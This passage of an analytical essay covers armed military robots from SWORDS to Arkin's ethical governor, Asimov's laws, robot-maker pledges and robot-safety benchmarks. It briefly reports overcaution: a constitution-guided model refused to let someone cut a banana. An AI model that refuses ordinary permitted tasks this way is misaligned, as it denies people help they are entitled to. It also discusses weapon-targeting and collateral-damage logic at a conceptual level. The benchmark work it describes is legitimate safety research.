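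### Eighteen robots become three

In December 2004 the Army planned to send 18 armed Talons to Iraq with a Stryker brigade the following March or April, according to *Armed Drones Rolling to Iraq* (2004), but the robots did not go. The Army had run safety tests in June 2004 and ran more in January 2005, then stopped to deal with what it had found. In May 2005, Sebasto still listed the weapon's safety during a loss of communications among the things not yet demonstrated.

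*Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'* (Gilmore, 2006) reported that an Army sergeant showing SWORDS at the Washington Auto Show in January 2006 expected it to reach Iraq that year. In May, Dean and Zecca wrote that combat units would start receiving it in the summer. By then two test robots had each run for more than 500 hours, exceeding the required 300. Soldiers had also tried SWORDS at a mock checkpoint, in urban exercises by day and night, and against a practice enemy. Zecca admitted that the testing had been "a struggle", according to Magnuson's *First armed ground robot readied for deployment* in National Defense magazine. He hoped to send up to 83 robots. Electronic Design's *Battle Droids Roll Into Harm's Way* dates the Army's approval to June 2006.

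Three robots finally reached Iraq in June 2007 with a brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division, but they never fired in combat. Senior Army leaders were uncomfortable about sending them on combat missions, so the soldiers kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags. "Why not just put it on a tripod," Quinn asked in an interview with Magnuson, in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*. A gun that stays in one place doesn't need tracks. Quinn also complained that the Army could not work out tactics for armed robots until it had enough of them to train with. Johnson had described much the same loop at Project Alpha.

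StrategyPage's *The Cylons Among Us* (2007) reported that the soldiers' commander had asked for another twenty. The Army had approved 80, but a spokesman quoted in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) said that limited funding was delaying them. At $200,000 each, 80 robots would have cost $16 million, about 3 percent of what the Army had meant to spend on the ground robots of Future Combat Systems. According to Magnuson, the office responsible for the purchase had not asked for the money. The shortage of funds therefore looks more like a result of the Army's doubts than a separate reason for stopping. A project official later confirmed that SWORDS had no current funding and that "some technical issues" remained, but did not say what they were.

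### What moved, and when

In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army executive in charge of ground combat systems, told a robotics conference in Pittsburgh that on SWORDS "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". He said that it had never fired on its own, but that "everybody lost confidence in it".

Popular Mechanics published the first remark, and other writers soon retold it as a mutiny. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) described robots in Iraq turning to aim at American troops, who had supposedly fought them off. The article was plainly written as a joke, but the idea of a near-massacre spread, along with headlines such as "Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq". In the remarks reporters quoted, Fahey did not say that the movement happened in Iraq or that the gun had pointed at anyone. The cradle could turn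 only 30 to 35 degrees to either side, so the gun could not have faced soldiers behind the robot unless the tracks had turned as well.

Foster-Miller called the story an urban legend. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* reported that the company's spokeswoman, Cynthia Black, acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor failed and the robot slid backwards down a hill. The company dealt with the first two faults by soldering connections twice and adding backup circuits. Fahey himself wrote in an email that SWORDS was still deployed.

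The company's account of the faults is believable, but what it said about the Army's plans was wrong, or at least misleading. It said the military had never intended to buy more than three robots, although Zecca had spoken publicly of 83. Magnuson later wrote, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, that one robot's chassis had moved without a command at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment. If so, at least one incident happened after certification, and the officers' nervousness is easy to understand. But he presented this as the story his magazine had heard, and Fahey had spoken of the gun moving, not the chassis.

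SWORDS moved without a command during development, but its gun never fired without one, and the three robots stayed in Iraq after the supposed revolt. The attack on American soldiers was a rumor, and nothing in Fahey's remarks supports it. It is uncertain whether a robot also malfunctioned in front of the officers.

Fahey worried that one serious accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 or 20 years. According to The Register, Popular Mechanics contrasted the treatment of SWORDS, which had only made people nervous, with that of the V-22 Osprey, which had killed 30 people in test flights and was in active service. The comparison is a little unfair to the Army, which could easily do without three robots. Uncommanded movement of a loaded weapon is also serious, even if no shot follows.

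### The counterinsurgency case against armed ground robots

Army Lieutenant Colonel Lisa Shay, who wrote *Pandora's Box* at the Naval War College in 2010, opposed using SWORDS and similar robots in Iraq and Afghanistan even if they worked. She assumed that a soldier would make every decision to fire, but still objected to arming the robots on grounds of law, counterinsurgency and professional ethics.

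The legal objection starts with the operator's limited perception. A soldier in a room can use all his senses, while an operator outside usually has only a camera and a microphone, and the camera shows a narrower and blurrier view than the eye. Concrete and steel block radio signals, so in a town the operator may have to stand within a few dozen yards of the robot and watch the screen while looking out for his own safety. Shay concluded that the operator would be more likely than a soldier in the room to mistake a civilian for a fighter.

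This weakens one of the best arguments for remote control, that an operator who is safe can wait before shooting. An operator across the street from a gunman is not very safe, but he is safer than the man who goes through the door, who may have half a second in a dark room to decide whether he is looking at a rifle. Shay did not compare error rates for the two, and the SWORDS trials that Dean and Zecca described do not show which would make fewer mistakes. Robots would plausibly do worse in a busy street and better in a dark cellar.

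Shay's second objection was that armed robots would help to lose the war. In a counterinsurgency, soldiers try to win people's support for their government and separate them from the insurgents. Army doctrine therefore called for precise force, respect for people's dignity, and often more risk to soldiers. Sending a tracked robot with a machine gun into a family's home would show the family little respect and suggest that Americans would rather endanger them than themselves.

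This is her strongest argument against the jobs that SWORDS's developers most wanted it to do, such as clearing rooms and searching houses. It is much weaker against guarding a base at night, which is closer to what the three robots did, because a machine gun on the perimeter is almost as intimidating with a soldier behind it.

The third objection concerns what soldiers owe to other people. Shay argued that society gives soldiers the right to inflict harm and that in return they must accept exposure to it. She was troubled by officers back from the Balkans who had told their men that nothing there was worth one of their lives. She also cited a 2006 Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. About 40 percent agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 55 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring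 or killing a noncombatant. She thought that giving these troops a weapon that put more distance between them and the people they shot would lead to more abuses.

The survey is disturbing, but it is only indirect evidence about robots. The same troops already had rifles and machine guns, and nobody had measured whether fighting through a screen made them behave worse. Taken strictly, the principle about risk would also rule out armor and artillery, which protect soldiers while they kill. The principle works better as a limit on armies, which should not move danger from their soldiers onto civilians.

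Supporters of armed ground robots could reply that the United States was already killing people with Predator drones. Shay answered that only a Predator can reach a target in remote mountains where there are no American troops, circle quietly for hours, and strike when few other people are nearby. Sending a ground force might warn the target or amount to an invasion. She saw no military necessity for an armed ground robot, because its operator is already close to the target and could often use his own weapon. He is also quieter than the robot, so he has a better chance of approaching unnoticed.

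Shay's answer shows that the Predator is a poor precedent, but it does not fully address the soldiers' original request. They wanted the robot because using their own weapons at close range was getting them killed. To reject that reason, she has to rely on her other claims, that the robot would endanger more civilians and that soldiers should accept the risk instead.

### MAARS and the 2013 firing demonstration

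Foster-Miller's parent company, QinetiQ North America, was already selling a replacement. On June 4, 2008, two months after Fahey's remarks, it announced that it had shipped the first Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System, or MAARS, to the US military (QinetiQ North America, 2008). MAARS carried a heavier machine gun, the M240B, and four grenade launchers. It was still remote-controlled, but it added non-lethal options, so an operator could respond to a suspicious person without using lethal force. The company also promised better control and safety than SWORDS.

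The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory funded MAARS. At a 2010 demonstration in a mock village at Fort Benning, Georgia, the robot moved out and laid down covering fire as intended. At another demonstration at Fort Benning in October 2013, QinetiQ, Northrop Grumman, HDT Robotics and iRobot, the maker of PackBot, showed prototypes that fired machine guns at pop-up targets 150 meters away, according to Lucas123's Slashdot post *Weaponized Robots Could Take Point In Future Military Ops*. Lieutenant Colonel Willie Smith, in charge of unmanned ground vehicles at the base, wanted the robots to become "members of the squad".

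Pop-up targets don't raise the problem that worried Shay, because everything that pops up on a firing range is meant to be shot. The demonstration also did little to change the Army's buying plans. Almost a decade after SWORDS went to Iraq, Magnuson found no armed ground robots in the US inventory and no established Army or Marine Corps program to buy any.

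## Asimov's Three Laws as a test for armed robots

News that the Army was putting a gun on a robot reminded many people of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which seem to forbid exactly that. Asimov, an American science-fiction writer, first set out all three in "Runaround", a short story published in March 1942:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm through inaction.
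2. A robot must obey human orders, except any that conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, as long as this does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which outranks the others. It forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, to let humanity come to harm.

### Stories about rules that go wrong

In most of Asimov's robot stories, the laws produce a result that nobody wanted. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. The selenium pool is dangerous to robots, so the Third Law pushes Speedy back harder the closer it gets. The men gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls it forward only weakly. Speedy circles the pool at the distance where the two forces balance, until one of the men walks into danger and the First Law takes over. Under a strict ranking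 of the laws, the order would have beaten self-protection and Speedy would have gone straight to the pool. Asimov's robots often weigh the laws against one another, which makes them hard to predict.

In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep destroying themselves by rushing to rescue people from radiation that is not yet harming them. Engineers therefore build some robots without the inaction clause. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall.

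In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, a detective realizes that a spaceship with a robot brain and no crew might assume that other ships also have nobody aboard, and so destroy them without knowingly harming anyone. A military can get around the First Law without deleting it by controlling what a robot believes about its targets.

### A sentry at the gate

Suppose a robot with a machine gun guards the gate of a base, and a soldier stands beside it. A man 50 meters away aims a rifle at the soldier, and an officer orders the robot to fire.

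Firing would injure a human being, so the First Law forbids it. The officer's order to fire doesn't change this, because the Second Law excludes orders that conflict with the First. But if the robot holds its fire, the soldier may die through its inaction, which the First Law also forbids, so an order to hold fire would be equally invalid. The Third Law is irrelevant because nobody is threatening the robot. If the robot has time to drive in front of the soldier and block the shot, the laws require it to do so, because self-protection ranks last. Otherwise, every option breaks the First Law.

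Asimov's laws rule out armed robots, since a robot could never obey an order to shoot a person. They would also rule out many support robots. A robot that carries ammunition to a machine-gun team helps to injure people, and so does a scout that marks a sniper's window. The inaction clause would even require a robot to stop its own side's soldiers from shooting, if it could. Bomb disposal and evacuating the wounded are among the few military jobs that the laws would clearly allow. People who cite Asimov against armed robots but approve of the ammunition carrier rely on a distinction that his laws do not make.

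Another military defect of the Second Law is that it does not specify whose orders the robot must obey. An enemy with a rifle could tell the robot to drop its gun, and it would have to do so.

### Attempts to repair the First Law

An obvious repair is to replace "human being" with "friend". The First Law then no longer protects the attacker, and the robot must shoot him, even without an order, because otherwise a friend would come to harm through its inaction. If the officer notices that the "attacker" is a boy with a toy and shouts at the robot to hold its fire, the robot will disobey as long as it classifies the toy as a rifle, because the First Law outranks orders.

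The repair also removes all protection from people who are neither friends nor enemies, such as a farmer walking past the gate. The science-fiction writer David Langford mocked this idea in 1985 with a law under which robots spare "authorized Government personnel" and kill intruders. Asimov raised a similar worry in his later novels, in which the people of the planet Solaria tell their robots that only those with a Solarian accent are human, so the robots can attack anyone else without breaking the First Law.

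To protect the farmer, the law would have to forbid injuring anyone who is not a lawful target. That rule is much better, but it is the same as the duty of distinction, which engineers had been unable to build into a robot.

Another way to repair the First Law is to weigh harms. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot surgeon that refuses to perform a life-saving operation because cutting injures the patient. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, had a language model amend the First Law to handle such cases, and the model added the idea of minimizing harm. This change lets the surgeon operate, but it gives odd results for the sentry.

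Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker has an 80 percent chance of killing the soldier if the robot holds fire. If the robot fires, it has a 90 percent chance of killing the attacker first, and if it fails, he still has an 80 percent chance of killing the soldier. Holding fire leads to 0.8 expected deaths and firing leads to 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.98, so a robot that counted all lives equally would let him shoot. If he were threatening two soldiers, the totals would be 1.6 and 1.06, and the robot would fire. If ten attackers were threatening two soldiers, it would probably hold fire. No army would accept such a sentry, and the law of armed conflict does not require armies to count attackers' lives this way, because its proportionality rule protects only civilians.

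Deleting the inaction clause would also end the deadlock, but the robot would then always hold its fire, so there would be no reason to arm it. The Zeroth Law is the least useful, because both sides in a war usually believe their own victory would be good for humanity. One of Asimov's robots eventually admits that "in practice, we could never decide" what harms humanity as a whole.

### From a joke about iRobot to "new laws"

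People were citing the laws against real military robots by April 2004, eight months after Project Alpha's announcement. *Bishop should go. Good idea* (eddydamascene, 2004), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, linked to reports that PackBot was scouting in combat and that a bomb had destroyed one. It quoted Colin Angle, the head of iRobot, who did not rule out arming such machines and joked that "we're not using these robots to hand out flowers". One reader, who believed the company was named after Asimov's collection *I, Robot*, wrote that it seemed to be violating the book's First Law. Another replied that PackBot was remote-controlled and so not a robot.

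The joke did not fit PackBot, which was unarmed. A machine that finds a bomb and is blown up in a soldier's place does what the First and Third Laws together require.

SWORDS was a more natural target. In March 2006, *U.S. Army Robots Break Asimov's First Law*, a post by the user buanzo on the technology site Slashdot, announced that the Army was deploying armed robots in Iraq, though the first ones arrived 15 months later. The post drew more than 800 comments. Many readers objected that a soldier verified the target and fired the gun, so the robot was not deciding to harm anyone. Some pointed out that, by that standard, guided missiles and Phalanx had been breaking the law for years, and one asked whether the German V-1 flying bomb had broken it in the Second World War. Others, who had read the stories more carefully, complained that people kept recommending the laws even though Asimov had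 spent a whole book showing how they fail.

The objection about the soldier is correct, because the laws are instructions for a machine that can understand an order and refuse it, and SWORDS could do neither. But the objection shows only that the soldier is responsible for the shot. It doesn't settle whether the Army should have armed the robot.

In April 2007 The Register presented Canning's targeting proposal as a new set of laws of robotics and called Asimov's laws "too restrictive" for war robots. Describing the proposal as new laws of robotics is a little misleading, because Canning's rule divides decisions between machines and people, while Asimov's First Law would forbid a robot to kill no matter who made the decision. Canning pointed out that Asimov's laws and *The Terminator* are both fiction. He was right that neither is evidence about real robots, but a rule from a story can still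 be a good one.

### What the scholars objected to

Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems researcher, examined the laws in two papers in 1993 and 1994. He concluded that Asimov's stories refute the idea they started from, that a set of rules can reliably control what robots do. The stories do show that short rules have gaps, and the sentry case is an example. They are weaker evidence about how often rules fail, because Asimov needed something to go wrong in each plot. Armies also control soldiers partly with written rules, and few people would prefer soldiers without any, even though those rules have gaps too.

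The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related difficulty in 2014. A robot can almost always do something to slightly reduce someone's risk of harm. If the First Law covers every such risk, the robot will never get around to obeying orders.

"Beyond Asimov" (2009), by the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods, moved the main duty from the robot to the people using it. Under its first law, people may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles, so a robot sentry would take orders from an officer but not from an attacker. The third gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can smoothly hand control to a person.

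These laws suit real machines much better. An early SWORDS that obeyed commands eight seconds late would have failed the first law even without firing a shot. However, the laws do not settle whether an army may arm a robot, because they rely on existing legal and professional standards, and the debate was about those standards.

Singer's book on military robots recorded a more practical objection from roboticists, who said they could not build in Asimov's laws, which "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" This was a strong argument in 2009, because a programmer would first have had to turn "harm" into something a sensor could measure. It is much weaker now that language models can take instructions in English.

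### The First Law as a demand on people

The laws are easier to defend as a moral demand on the people who make and use robots. Asimov thought they applied to every tool, which should be safe to use, do its job unless that endangers the user, and stay intact. But applied to tools, the laws mainly protect the user. A rifle that is safe for its owner to fire satisfies them, and so would a SWORDS robot with a good kill switch.

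A stricter version is that nobody should build a machine for injuring people, whoever controls it. This answers the objection that a soldier fires the gun, because it applies to the soldier and the manufacturer as well. But it condemns ordinary rifles and tanks just as much. A pacifist can accept that, but anyone who thinks some wars are justified needs another reason to treat a gun on a robot differently from a gun in a soldier's hands. Even Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, who compares the laws to ordinary human morality, allows that people make an exception for war.

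British researchers made the same exception in a set of principles published in 2011. They wrote that nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, "except in the interests of national security". An army will nearly always say that its armed robots serve national security, so the principle mostly restricts non-military robots.

The demand is most convincing when applied to makers of general-purpose robots. People will let a machine into their homes and workplaces only if they can trust it not to hurt them, and a company can promise that without taking a position on war.

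### The 2022 pledge

Six companies made roughly that promise in October 2022: Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. In their open letter, ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, they pledged not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software for them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible". According to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, worried about individuals attaching makeshift weapons to robots they had bought.

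The letter objects to weapons on remote-controlled robots as well as autonomous ones, so the pledge applies whether or not a person fires the weapon. The companies wrote, however, that they were not taking issue with "existing technologies" that governments use for defense and law enforcement. The Verge's *Robot makers including Boston Dynamics pledge not to weaponize their creations* (2022) pointed out that the signatories could still sell robots for military scouting, and that Ghost Robotics, whose four-legged robots had already carried guns, did not sign. The company's chief executive said that because it sold to the military, "we don't know what they do with them".

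Unitree's robots have since appeared with weapons several times. In a letter, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cited a Unitree robot with a rifle in a 2024 exercise by Chinese and Cambodian troops. The research company Kharon described a Chinese military video from April 2025, "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot with Unitree's logo fires an automatic rifle at a target. That July, a college in Chongqing showed two more Unitree robots in a training exercise, one with a rifle and the other with a rocket launcher. The US Marines had also tested a rocket launcher on a Unitree robot in November 2023.

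Unitree says its products are for civilian use and that it does not sell to China's military. After Russian media showed one of its robots with a rocket launcher, a co-founder told the South China Morning Post that the company could not trace the machine, and blamed resellers. That is plausible for a mass-market product. According to Reuters' *How U.S. military funding propelled China’s robot dogs*, Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and its Go2 model costs $1,600. Kharon could not establish how the Chinese army got the robots either.

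North University of China, which does weapons research for the military, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree's pledge, that it was buying the company's products for "weapon science and technology". A careful review of the customer's intentions should have revealed this purpose. There is no proof that Unitree has armed a robot itself, so it may have kept its promise not to do so, but it has not prevented others from arming its robots. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies.

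Boston Dynamics has done better, partly because of its employees. It had agreed to sell its Spot robot to a police supplier that wanted to fit it with flash-bang grenades, which stun people with light and noise. According to Semafor's *Worker backlash over ‘flash bang’ grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal*, an internal ethics committee had approved the sale, but the company withdrew after staff protested. A spokesperson said the deal risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge".

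A dispute later in 2026 involved unarmed robots. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was to receive four modified Spots for inspecting tunnels and other dangerous places, under a contract worth about $1.3 million. Cybernews' *Boston Dynamics workers revolt over $1.3 million ICE robot dog deal* reported that more than 300 of the company's roughly 1,400 employees had signed a petition against the deal. Management went ahead with it. The terms of sale prohibit customers from arming the robots or using them to harm or intimidate people, and the company can end a customer's license or stop its software updates. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot* reported that the petitioners did not want their work to help an agency that, in their view, brutalizes civilians. A pledge about weapons does not address that concern,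 but the First Law might, because an unarmed robot can also contribute to harm.

### Constitutions for robots

While the companies relied on people's promises, Google DeepMind returned to Asimov's idea of giving the robot rules. Sermanet and colleagues use the term *robot constitution* for a list of rules in ordinary language at the start of a model's instructions. Before the robot acts, the model checks whether the proposed action breaks any of these rules.

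The researchers generated most of their constitutions from examples of danger. They took photographs of ordinary homes and offices, used one model to suggest a hazard and another to add it to the image, and asked for rules that would prevent an accident. A chainsaw added to a tabletop led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Software then merged thousands of these rules and dropped those that overlapped or conflicted.

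To compare constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark. It contains pictures like these, written scenes based on injury reports from US hospitals, and moral dilemmas, some from science fiction. The model judges whether an instruction, such as leaving a lit stove unattended, is undesirable or breaks the constitution. Its score is how often it agrees with human judges. The test set has 2,273 instructions, of which 1,140 have human labels. In a second, "adversary" mode, the researchers told the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution, to test whether the rules could restrain a model with bad values. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Guessing would score about 50 percent.

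| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best generated constitution | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Asimov's laws did surprisingly well for three sentences, but most of the benefit came in adversary mode. In normal mode, they raised the model's score by only 1.5 points over having no rules, and that comparison is rough because the model without rules answered a vaguer question. Amending the laws to cover awkward cases made them worse, perhaps because a phrase such as "minimize harm" leaves more to the judgment of a model whose values are inverted. The best constitution was about 800 times as long as Asimov's laws, too long for a person to check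 easily or for a robot to consult quickly.

Long constitutions can still produce silly results. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its rules protected fragile items.

Judging a written scene is also easier than acting safely. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of the ASIMOV benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, in September 2025. The three leading models at the time identified the most likely injury in a written scene in 92.3 percent of cases on average. Given a picture and a physical limit, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms, models pointed to forbidden objects in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. In July 2026 Google DeepMind added another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures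 whether the model directing a robot refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

Newer models have improved, but unevenly. In October 2026, *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six of them on four harmful instructions, including one to mutilate a human-shaped object. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, refused the mutilation instruction in most trials. A month later, *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the same two models could cause accidents while controlling robots. Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. A robot can therefore refuse an order to do harm and still fail to detect the danger in carrying out an ordinary one.

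These experiments answer the roboticists' objection that nobody could program English, but they do not resolve the sentry's dilemma. The benchmarks mostly cover kitchens, workplaces and hospitals, where people largely agree on what counts as harm. One of the generated constitutions begins with an instruction always to put human safety and well-being first, and a sentry that followed it would face the same dilemma as one that followed the First Law. An army that wanted its robot to shoot would have to write a different constitution, based on the law of armed conflict. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already tried to put that law into software in a design he called an "ethical governor".

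## Software that applies the laws of war

In 2006, Arkin, director of the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Georgia Tech, proposed the project that led to the ethical governor. According to Communications of the ACM, the US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years to survey opinion on lethal robots, design a system that would keep them within the law, and build a demonstration. Arkin asked whether software could judge people better than soldiers do, a task Canning had tried to avoid giving it.

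### Better than soldiers?

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, which would save civilians even though the robots would still make mistakes. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) adopt the same goal in *Robots in War* and say it appears to be a low standard, given how often troops act unlawfully.

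Like Project Alpha and Hilliker, Arkin argues that a robot does not get angry or frightened, and that it can hold its fire because it has no life to protect. He adds that robots could have better sensors, combine information from more sources, and avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working beside soldiers could also report crimes, although Lin and colleagues worry that being recorded would damage trust within a squad.

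His evidence about soldiers came largely from the 2006 Army survey that Shay also used, in which troops in Iraq answered anonymously.

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

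Seventeen percent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. About 10 percent admitted having hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged Iraqi property when it was not necessary. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to do so.

In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official said that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. That is hard to reconcile with the 10 percent, which the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported in its first sentence. But that figure covers kicks and broken property, so it does not show how often soldiers kill unlawfully, which is the rate an armed robot would have to beat. The survey also supports better training in battlefield ethics, a cheaper remedy than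 robots. The Department of Defense's response, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), covered ways to improve that training.

Arkin's inference is also weak because soldiers kill civilians by mistake as well as in anger. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 people, 20 in anger and 80 by mistake. Robots that never got angry but made 30 percent more of these mistakes would kill 104. Robots would not remove all deliberate misconduct either. Almost 10 percent of the troops said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish its mission, and such a unit might also modify a robot's rules.

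### How the governor decides

Arkin thinks battlefield ethics is easier to build into a machine than everyday ethics. According to Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he starts with two requirements. The rules of engagement must oblige the robot to attack, and the attack must not conflict with any law of war.

The robot's ordinary control software finds a target and proposes to attack it. The governor sits between that software and the weapons, and can block the attack. (Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.) It works in four steps:

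1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". Each identification has a certainty score, which must reach a threshold chosen before the mission.
2. It checks the *forbidding constraints*, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, the robot may not fire.
3. It checks the *obligating constraints*, which come from the rules of engagement for that mission, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If none of them applies, the robot may not fire.
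4. It looks for a weapon and an aiming point that would keep collateral damage acceptable for a target of that importance. If there is none, the robot may not fire.

Let *λ* be the certainty score and *τ* the threshold. Let each *F* be true if a particular prohibition applies, and each *O* be true if a particular obligation applies. The first three steps then permit an attack only if

(*λ* ≥ *τ*) and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or … or *F*ₘ) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or … or *O*ₙ).

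One prohibition therefore outweighs any number of obligations. If someone forgets to load an obligation, the robot spares a target it was supposed to attack, but if someone forgets to load a prohibition, the robot may attack a hospital without any warning that the rule is missing.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) requires that a robot be obligated to attack as well as permitted to, whereas most lawyers would ask only whether the attack is permissible. The paper adds this requirement partly because an obligation shows who is responsible, since somebody wrote the order under which the robot fired. The requirement also prevents the robot from killing every lawful target it meets, but it does not allow the robot to show mercy. A soldier who sees an enemy bathing in a river may lawfully shoot him but decide not to, while a robot with an obligation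 to attack enemy soldiers would fire unless a person stopped it.

### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In the first scenario, based on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban, the aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered at a funeral. The fighters are inside the kill zone and the aircraft has identified them, so its control software proposes an attack. But they are in a cemetery, which the team classed as a cultural landmark, and the governor blocks the attack because attacking targets near cultural landmarks is prohibited.

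This result is cautious, but the prohibition does not quite match the law. The law protects cultural property but generally not fighters who stand near it, and even the property can lose its protection if a force uses it for military purposes. To make the law checkable by a computer, the team had to replace a legal judgment with a distance. An enemy who learned that distance could avoid attack by meeting in cemeteries.

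In the second scenario, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the mission's rules require the aircraft to attack. The governor first evaluates the weapon most likely to succeed, a 500-pound guided bomb with a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy. It rejects aiming points from which the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building, then finds one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi. It approves the attack because the target is important enough to justify low collateral damage.

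The aircraft also carried four Hellfire missiles. In the team's invented figures, each had a 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy and endangered civilians only within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. If the chances are independent, firing all four would have a 59 percent chance of success (1 − 0.8⁴), probably without harming anyone in the taxi. A commander might reasonably prefer the missiles, but the governor never checks them because it stops at the most effective weapon that passes the test. This rule could breach the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

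### Overrides and signatures

One operator can immediately stop an attack that the governor has allowed, but permitting an attack it has blocked requires separate codes from two authorized people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The system first shows the operator each rule he may be breaking and makes him check it off. It then records the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues considered not letting people override a block, so that the system could err only by not firing.

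They described the override as a switch that reverses whatever the governor has decided. Taken literally, this is dangerous. An operator might press it to stop an attack just as the governor changed from permitting the attack to forbidding it, and the switch would then permit it again. The two-person rule should catch the error, but a separate stop button would avoid it.

Before the mission, a program called the responsibility advisor checks the operator's identity and training, then shows him every obligation to use lethal force, one at a time. He must accept each one, read about similar past cases and type his name. The team tested the program by having an experimenter play an inexperienced user. The test showed that the right warnings appeared on the screen, but it didn't measure whether real operators would read them.

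### What the demonstration left out

*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army, called the project a complete success because its goals were to gauge opinion and to build and test a prototype. All the tests were simulations, and they used an aircraft, not a ground robot. The simulation supplied the governor with the hospital's location and a list of which vehicles belonged to the enemy. In a real town, the 2,000-foot danger zone around the bomb would cover nearly half a square mile, and the governor would need data on who was in it.

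Arkin's team called accurate target identification a "major assumption" of the research, and Arkin listed better software for telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remained. The project therefore showed that a computer can apply written rules to facts it already has, but not that a robot can obtain those facts by looking at people in a street.

The governor could be useful without settling that problem. Arkin and colleagues suggested that the responsibility advisor might also work with remotely operated robots. A governor on a robot like SWORDS could block a soldier's shot at a marked hospital but could not fire by itself. Most of Arkin's evidence about angry soldiers supports this arrangement at least as well as it supports autonomous weapons.

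### Who is responsible for a wrongful death?

In "Killer Robots" (2007), Sparrow argued that using fully autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they became good at recognizing lawful targets. His argument has five premises:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for wrongful deaths in it.
2. If an autonomous weapon kills someone wrongfully, the candidates are its designers, the commander who sent it and the machine.
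3. The designers are not responsible if they warned that it might choose wrongly.
4. The commander is not responsible, because he did not control the machine's choice.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.

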